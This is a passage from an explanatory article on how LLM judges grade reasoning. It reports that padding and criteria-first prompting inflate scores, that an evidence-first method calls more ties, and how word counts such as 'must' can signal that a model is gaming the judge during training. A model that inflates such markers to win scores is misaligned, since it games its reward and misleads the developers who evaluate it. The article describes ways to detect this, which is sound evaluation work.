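| Criteria, then verdict | 9–14 points | 8–14 points | 76–82% |
| Quoted evidence first | 0–2 points | 0–2 points | 5–22% |

Padding and tone influenced the judges more when they considered criteria, even though a padded summary should lose points for conciseness. This is a reason for caution in grading ethical answers, where the use of criteria is common. A criterion such as fluency may legitimize higher scores for the style a judge already prefers.

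The evidence-first method looks much better, but part of its advantage comes from calling more ties. When the judges compared two unlabeled paraphrases of the same content, where a tie was the right answer, they called a tie 82% to 94% of the time with this method and almost never when they gave a verdict straight away. A judge that called everything a tie would also be unaffected by padding, so the method needs a matching test in which the reasons are edited. Tapwal and colleagues studied only summaries and didn't report confidence intervals.

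For moral answers, the instructions should require the judge to quote the words that explain why one consideration matters more. Otherwise, a careless judge could quote an empty claim of weighing as evidence. In the sound answer to the manager, the judge could quote the statement that the colleague only needs to know when she will be back, but it would find nothing to quote in an answer containing only a claim that the two sides were weighed.

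### What markers are still useful for

Connectives can still help a reader check a long answer, because words like "because" and "so" often join a claim to the reason for it. The reader can then ask whether each reason is true and relevant. This is only a starting point, since writers give many reasons without a connective.

Counts are also a good way to describe style, which requires no assumption about the quality of the reasons. A developer may want to know whether a new model's answers use "must" more often or contain fewer hedges than the old model's, simply because users have to read the new answers.

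A change in the counts can also be a sign that a judge is rewarding the wrong thing. If "must" becomes much more common during training, the developer can add or remove the word in a fixed set of answers, in places where it makes no real difference, and score them again. Higher scores with "must" would show that the judge is at least part of the cause. The developer should then fix the judge rather than penalise the word, so that the count remains useful as a warning sign. Steady counts don't guarantee that the reasoning is still good, because a model can keep writing "because" just as often while the reasons after it get worse.
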